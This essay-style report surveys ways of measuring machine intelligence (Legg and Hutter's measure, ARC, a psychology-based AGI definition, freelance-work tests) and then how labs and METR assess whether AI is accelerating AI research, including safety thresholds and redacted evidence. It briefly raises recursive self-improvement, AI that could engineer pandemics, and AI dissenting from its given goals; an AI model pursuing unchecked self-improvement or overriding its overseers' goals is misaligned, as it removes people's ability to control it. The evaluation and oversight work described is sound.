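Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no procedure can find the complexity of each one. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell in advance which ones will. Legg and Hutter suggested sampling environments at random instead. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the measure and conceded that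 the original is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

Legg and Hutter wrote that their measure is "in no way anthropocentric" and depends on no subjective criteria. The first claim is fair, but the second isn't, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which they called the reference machine. Suppose chess takes 3 bits to describe on another reference machine and the coin game takes 8. The chess machine now scores 0.125 and the learner 0.002, which reverses their ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the order, but expected it to matter little for capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

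Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They described an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and doing nothing leads to heaven, any agent that begins by doing nothing scores above 0.999, and no agent can reach 1. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone can say which reference machines are natural, and nobody has managed to.

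The formula contains other hidden choices too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments of up to 100 bits, even though nearly all environments are more complex. An agent also gets no credit for asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, because only reward counts. The measure doesn't account for how much computing an agent uses.

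For anyone waiting for the singularity, the main defect of Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale is that it doesn't show where humans fall. Legg and Hutter could only guess, and they suspected that people might not score high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain deals with input from human senses. Later schemes went back to comparing machines with people.

### Levels of AGI

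Legg also worked on *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It grades a system by where it would rank among skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everybody, and anything below the median is "emerging". The proposal grades generality separately, so a chess program can be superhuman and still narrow.

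The scheme judges only what a system can do, which is an advantage because outsiders often cannot see how it does it. But a percentile is a rank among people, so the scale stops at the best human. Two machines that both outperform everyone get the same grade, even if one is far better than the other. The scheme therefore cannot measure differences above the best human, which is the range Good's argument is about.

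### Puzzles that people can solve

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice or data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge. Each puzzle in his test, ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

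The human standard for the ARC puzzles is unusual because a score of 100% matches what a panel of people can solve between them, and a typical person working alone might well score less. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a competition built on the puzzles, two people tried the private puzzles of the original version. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. In the harder second version, at least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who attempted it. A puzzle that eight out of ten people had failed could therefore qualify.

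The third version replaces puzzles with interactive environments. The player has to explore, form a model of how the environment works, decide what to aim for with few rewards as a guide, and then plan. Early in its life it looked like a wall. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* records. In July 2026 the record stood at 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November the results that ARC Prize publishes were these:

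| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Such scores depend heavily on the test conditions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model family scores 62.7% when it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reran the test with its own settings and announced a win over Anthropic. ARC Prize replied that identical conditions make the comparison between companies fair.

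ARC Prize is right about comparisons between companies, but OpenAI has the better case on comparisons between machines and people, because no person playing a game forgets their reasoning after every move. The dispute also shows how much such a test can matter to a company, which will rerun it rather than let a rival hold the record.

### A definition from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues complained that people keep moving the criteria for AGI as machines meet them. They defined AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Their co-authors include Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, both early investors in Anthropic, so some of the people who funded the pursuit of AGI have also helped define it.

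The definition relies on *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The theory puts the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that they dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. An assessor gives the machine tasks adapted from human tests, such as recalling the gist of a story some time after reading it or working out which flat shape folds into a cube.

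| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

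The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around such gaps, for instance by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of every session because it cannot remember the last one. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that using them makes a system look more general than it is.

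The total depends on the weights. GPT-5 would have scored 66% if its three strongest abilities had counted double, and 49% if speed, memory storage and working memory had. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that a system with no memory from one session to the next can still earn nine points for speed, and doubted that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average. A geometric mean, for example, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead. They say that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

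### Does a model of people fit a machine?

Like *g*, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ. An ability that all healthy adults share to the same degree barely affects the correlations the theory is based on, even if that ability is essential. A machine might lack such an ability, and tests based on human differences could easily fail to detect that.

Tests of human ability also use one skill to estimate others. In a two-minute test, a psychologist asks someone to repeat a string of digits backwards, because people who do this well tend to be good at other tasks that need working memory. A machine that repeats the digits well may do nothing else well, just as Deep Blue was good only at chess.

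One remedy is to look for correlations among machines instead. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found AI systems' abilities to be highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. Machines might therefore have a general factor of their own, but it could mostly reflect the developer's budget, which has no counterpart in people. The correlations alone cannot establish their cause, as Thomson showed for people in 1916.

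The theory is more defensible as a list of abilities to test. It covers abilities that people building chatbots might not have thought to test, and psychologists settled it before anyone had a stake in which model would pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions of AGI, gives the definition based on this theory high marks because a company cannot drop the abilities its model lacks without openly revising the definition. It marks the definition down for not saying whether a machine may wait for a person's prompt or has to act on its own. Both judgments seem fair. Because the checklist was made for people, it can show that a machine has gaps but is much less able to show that it has none.

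### Easy for people

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked machines the same easy questions repeatedly, which psychologists have little reason to do with adults. They wrote 136 short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each, 544 in all. They gave each of 18 models every question six times.

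The main score is the probability that a model answers correctly on four tries at a question and four tries at each of its three variants, sixteen answers in all. This is a severe standard. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

(*c* / 6) × ((*c* − 1) / 5) × ((*c* − 2) / 4) × ((*c* − 3) / 3)

A model that gives five right answers out of six has an ordinary score of 83% but a consistency score of only a third. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and their consistency scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4%. Its single-try accuracy was 97.8%, which would have given it a consistency score of about 70% if its errors had fallen at random. It scored higher because its errors cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

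About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something points. Longer reasoning helped a lot with text but little with pictures. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising effort from low to high added 42 percentage points in mathematical and symbolic tasks and 3 in vision. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose wording the researchers had changed.

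Kelly and colleagues also gave the original questions to human volunteers and found that people and models struggle with different things. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models. The researchers had picked questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the correlation doesn't describe all questions. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and machines.

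The results also don't show that people are more reliable. On the final test's questions, individual people working without calculators were right 90.8% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three in four people could solve. The best models scored higher than that on a single try. No one asked the volunteers the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

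### Paid work

A more direct comparison is to give the machine a person's job. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

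The index doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, so most of the objections to human mental tests don't apply to it. The finished project is what the client wanted, so nobody has to assume that one skill indicates another. However, the index covers only work that people can do remotely and deliver as a file, and it provides little information about why an agent failed.

Taken together, the tests make "human level" hard to identify. In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, the leading models scored full or nearly full marks on ARC's interactive environments, made mistakes on pictures of coffee mugs, and did worse than a professional on well over half of freelance projects. Someone who believed in a single turning point could use these results to argue either that machines passed it months ago or that they are still years away.

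### Whose definition?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that people cannot agree on what AGI means because intelligence is what philosophers call a *thick concept*. Like "healthy" or "cruel", the word "intelligent" both describes something and judges it. To define it, people have to decide which abilities are worth having, and they disagree about that for reasons that no experiment can remove.

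They sorted the existing definitions by the choices behind them:

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an achievement? | Economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Other things people value as well (*Levels of AGI*) |
| Does it need a body? | No (*Levels of AGI*) | Yes: it should make coffee in a stranger's kitchen (Steve Wozniak) |
| Whose intelligence is the standard? | One person's (most tests) | All of humanity's combined (Bostrom, in places) |
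| Is choosing good goals part of it? | No (Legg and Hutter) | Yes: it should be able to dissent from the goals people give it (a possibility they raise themselves) |

Some of these choices are mistaken for technical ones. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without giving a reason, though they are no harder to score than mental ones. Its stated aim is a neutral common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one language can be best for all three, since people have to decide which risks matter before measuring them. They also cite sociologists who found that once an organisation builds its work around a measure, the measure starts to change what it was meant to record, as university rankings have done.

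Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI will affect to have a say in the definition, such as through citizens' assemblies. This is easier to defend for a law or a public contract than for a laboratory test. A citizens' assembly could sensibly decide whether a machine should be allowed to care for the elderly, but it is less obvious what it would add to a test that counts coffee mugs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that a definition more sensitive to social context might be harder to apply and make systems harder to compare.

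The practical reply is that human ability is the right standard because people are the alternative to machines. An employer choosing between a person and a program wants to know which does the job better, however intelligence is defined. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early researchers, proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs a machine can do acceptably. The choice of jobs still reflects values, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would point out, but they are the values of the people who pay for the work, and anyone can see them.

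The same reply applies to safety when abilities are considered one at a time. If an attack on a power grid has so far needed a team of experts, it matters a great deal whether a machine can now do their work. Hendrycks and colleagues list several such systems separately from AGI, including an AI that could engineer a pandemic and a "recursive" AI that could carry out all of AI research without human help, and they say that some of these could arrive before AGI. An AI could design a virus or a better version of itself without matching a well-educated adult at remembering films or keeping a beat, so a government that waited for a score of 100% could act too late on both.

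## How do evaluators test for AI that speeds up AI research?

Good described machines that design better machines but offered no way to tell when the process had begun. Companies now try to detect it. Since 2023 the leading laboratories have published safety frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the steps they will take when a model acquires one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include AI research. The nonprofit METR, which tests the most capable AI models, explains why in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Some economic models predict that automated research could pack many years of progress into months. Most of the numbers in this debate come from METR or from the companies themselves.

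### Good's loop as a company rule

Anthropic's threshold is the closest to Good's argument. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it has two conditions. Progress must be running, or about to run, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Automated research must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

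OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It has two levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Make its case in a risk report, which outside reviewers examine |
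| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Hold back deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | An agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Have safeguards in place during development too, and halt until it has specified them |
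| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI that has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighten security, and review the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised more. They tied each level of capability to fixed safeguards and, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies more on a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports and external review. Much therefore depends on how well the company measures its own pace and on who checks the measurement.

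OpenAI's Critical level is harder to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay that compares OpenAI's red line with Anthropic's, argues that OpenAI's would be triggered too late. At five times the normal pace, three months would bring fifteen months of ordinary progress and seven months would bring almost three years, and OpenAI has not specified how many months "several" is. It also has not defined what makes two generations of model equivalent. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safety documentation that no outside evaluator had examined.

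### Measuring machines in human hours

To apply any of these thresholds, evaluators need a measure of how much research work an AI can do. The best known is METR's *time horizon*. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and times skilled people as they do them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Agents nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

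*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

*P* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *k* sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 1/2, so *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *P* is a logistic function of the logarithm of *t*, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

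METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. For an 80% chance of success the figure was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. A curve through those two points has a *k* of about 0.6 and gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
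| 48 hours | 30% |

An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, so no one could leave it alone with tasks that long. It also fails about one in twenty-five of the tasks that take a person four minutes.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used the time horizon to show how fast its models had improved. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about 4 minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about 1.5 hours, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours. This 180-fold increase amounts to about 7.5 doublings in 24 months, or one every 3.2 months.

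Yet Anthropic says the horizon doubles about every four months. The difference comes mostly from the starting point. In the first year the horizon grew from 4 minutes to 90, which is 4.5 doublings at 2.7 months each. In the second it grew from 90 minutes to 720, which is three doublings at four months each. Opus 3 was a low starting point, since OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached a similar horizon a year earlier. A trend line fitted to all the leading models depends much less on any one of them than a line drawn between two. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 6 hours rather than 12, the doubling time over the two years would rise only to 3.7 months.

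The human timings are another source of error. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take an expert in that code an hour or two. If the ratio is the same for tasks of every length, the doubling time doesn't change, because all the times shrink by the same factor. But the gap matters a lot to a company that wants to know whether a model can replace its own staff.

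METR had earlier estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised 2026 test, calculated that they were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow once companies were using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and had less room to increase it.

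Accelerating progress in AI capabilities does not show that AI is speeding up research, because people may have found a better way to train models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. A single new technique could produce that pattern even if AI did none of the research.

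Evaluators are also running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, but METR could not say how much longer without new tasks. The essay on OpenAI's threshold proposes that companies halt when the time horizon passes two months, about 20 times as long. Testing for that would first require building tasks that take a person two months or more and paying people to do them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outsider's reading of the company's 186-page report, models had also saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests, and the company kept its estimate of the risk at "low" with noticeably less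 conviction.

### What Anthropic found at home

Tests on prepared tasks cannot show whether a laboratory is moving faster. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses Anthropic's internal records. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain, because the measure counts lines and ignores quality. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the real figure was lower.

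Two experiments are closer to actual research. In one, Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still giving correct results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original code is, so they don't measure how much faster a real training run would be. They do show that models overtook people at a well-defined task within a year.

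The other experiment tested judgement. Anthropic went through sessions in which a researcher had worked with Claude on an open problem, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken what proved to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

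The researcher had chosen badly at each of those moments. A footnote reports that the models won only about 20% of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. A model with both scores would have beaten the researcher at about 42% of the moments in the two sets combined, though neither set is a fair sample of a researcher's day. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both were measured on the same set of moments.

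### Giving the machine a real research problem

Anthropic also records how often Claude succeeds at real work its staff give it. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. A person would normally have needed two or three days.

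Another copy of Claude decides which sessions succeeded, so the reported success rate may be too high. As the agents improve, people probably give them harder tasks, so a steady success rate could hide progress. At OpenAI, agents still finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, though the tasks differ from Anthropic's.

A public test called CORE-Bench comes closer to scientific work. The model receives the data and code that scientists used for a paper and has to reproduce their results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than finding one, because the scientists have already chosen the question and the method. Such a test can also become less informative over time, because later models may learn the published results in training.

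Anthropic's project on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one went further, because nobody knew the answer in advance. AI agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But people had written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a measure of progress. Anthropic describes the same division across its own work, where Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals.

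### METR inside Anthropic

AI models could speed up a company's research even if they invented nothing, because people with good assistants try more ideas. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR look for this effect inside the company. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with the company's records. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but it did not ask to use those models.

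In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that the METR team was not unanimous.

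The public part of the evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

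The figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

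METR also tried to estimate how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the largest of these. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the rise, AI alone would have taken it to 1.8, a little short of Anthropic's threshold. But the 80% estimate is too uncertain to show that AI's contribution fell short, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

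Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason for them is fair if the details really do speed up research, since publishing them would add to the acceleration that METR is trying to measure. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR on the question of cause, which depends most on judgement.

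Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached the company's threshold of twofold. Brinsa compared this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible" that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, which none of the methods described here could distinguish from 2.

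METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, thought the same evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it.

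### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra argued that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work. In her model, progress comes from bigger training runs and better methods. If each has contributed half, and training runs keep growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, from 0.5 + 0.5 to 0.5 + 1.5. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

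Researchers find better methods by having ideas and running experiments, which need computers. If labour and computing matter equally, progress varies with the square root of each. Tripling progress with the same computers then takes nine times (3<sup>2</sup>) as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra put the range at four to nine times. She raised her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour.

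In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times in October, which Cotra thought fitted surprisingly well. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered by clicking an emoji. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how much labour matters relative to computing. If labour mattered only half as much, progress would vary with the cube root of labour, and tripling progress would take 27 times the labour.

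Evaluators can also estimate the same quantity from lines of code. METR (2026) considered a researcher who used to spend half the day coding and now produces eight times as much code. The same kind of model implies that the researcher's output is 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times what it was, assuming each line is as useful as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles.

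People's own reports of how much AI helps them can be wrong. In METR's first trial, in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. Later trials probably underestimated the benefit of AI. METR (2026) found that programmers were withholding the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because the trial might have required them to do those tasks without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

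METR's May 2026 survey distinguished speed from value (METR, 2026). People may use AI to quickly do tasks that were not worth doing before, which inflates the measured gain in speed. It is unclear whether this applies to an example from Anthropic. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000, so they had some value, but Anthropic would be unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on them.

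### The critics

The writer Eryk Salvaggio objects that the successes are on tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as whether a program runs or a training script is faster. A model can practise such tasks millions of times and an evaluator can score them easily, so the training and the tests favour the same kind of work. The tests may therefore provide little evidence about research whose value can't be determined by running a program. METR's finding has this limitation, since it covers well-specified tasks and METR is uncertain how far it extends to others.

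The objection applies to Anthropic's supervision project, since the agents had a score to aim at. The company's test of next steps only partly answers the objection, because Claude was the judge. The stronger reply is that much of AI research can be checked automatically. A better training method produces a better score, and a laboratory can have thousands of agents looking for better methods. Machines don't need good judgement about history or friendship to speed up AI research this way, but someone has to decide which scores are worth raising, and people still do that.

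In 2014, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam asked on the novelist Charles Stross's blog why an intelligence explosion had not already happened. He pointed out that Intel had tens of thousands of people and vast numbers of computers designing better chips, which then helped to design the next ones. This kind of feedback loop, which Good had described, had run for decades, but the time between generations had stayed about the same.

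METR's assessment is the best reply so far, because it found a change of pace. In Intel's loop, machines helped with calculation but the number of engineers grew only by hiring, whereas an AI that does an engineer's work adds to the labour. But an explosion would require the gains to keep growing. A laboratory that used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20 has doubled its pace, but it will improve at a constant rate if its gains stay at 20. Two measurements of speed, one before October 2025 and one after, cannot show whether the gains will keep growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, understood METR to have observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He also noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell how thorough it was.

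Mowshowitz conceded that sceptics who look only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and brought no lasting change. The unreleased models make that argument harder to maintain, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who takes rapid automation seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

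METR sharply criticized the evidence in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which argued that the danger of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low and relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR replied that the survey was too small and its answers too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR made this criticism nine months before it reported strong signs of acceleration,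 so it is difficult to dismiss METR as simply promoting the company.

### Who chooses what to measure

The singularity narrative clearly shaped the question of whether AI is speeding up AI research, however evaluators answer it. A firm that sells coding tools needs to know whether they help its customers, but it has no commercial need to know whether its own progress is running at twice the historical rate. That second question makes sense only to someone who already expects a feedback loop. It reached evaluators by a short route, because METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after years in the circles that took the idea of an intelligence explosion most seriously.

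The idea of a singularity has also shaped the choice of tasks. Evaluators test programming and machine learning because AI would need those skills to speed up its own development. They therefore have detailed data on the work at which AI improves fastest, but little on nursing, teaching or diplomacy. Readers who see only the headline figure may mistake the length of software tasks for a measure of general intelligence. Nothing in METR's method supports that reading, but a single number that doubles at regular intervals fits easily with the old idea that intelligence rises along one scale.

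The companies write the thresholds, hold the data and decide how much others may see. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. But midway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR could do nothing about it. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future for criticising the redactions.

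Companies have incentives to report both high and low figures for how much AI speeds up their research. A company that is about to sell shares may want investors to read that its AI is helping to build its successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working about twice as fast as a year before, which was good publicity. But the same finding brings a company closer to its own safety threshold, which gives it a reason to report a low number. In August, the company gave the public a more modest account than the one in its private report, which is hard to explain if all talk of self-improving AI is marketing.

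METR and other safety organisations also have a stake in the results, since alarming ones bring attention and donations. The usual safeguard is to have people with different interests repeat the measurement. Anyone with enough money can time programmers on a set of tasks, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement behind the figure of two without records that only Anthropic can supply.

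## What do forecasts of superhuman AI do to the field?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and called for a pause in development. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small group that writes forecasts and scenarios. Researchers have been predicting when thinking machines would arrive since the 1950s, and the early predictions were badly wrong.

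### Seventy years of dates

| Forecaster | Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after 39 years |
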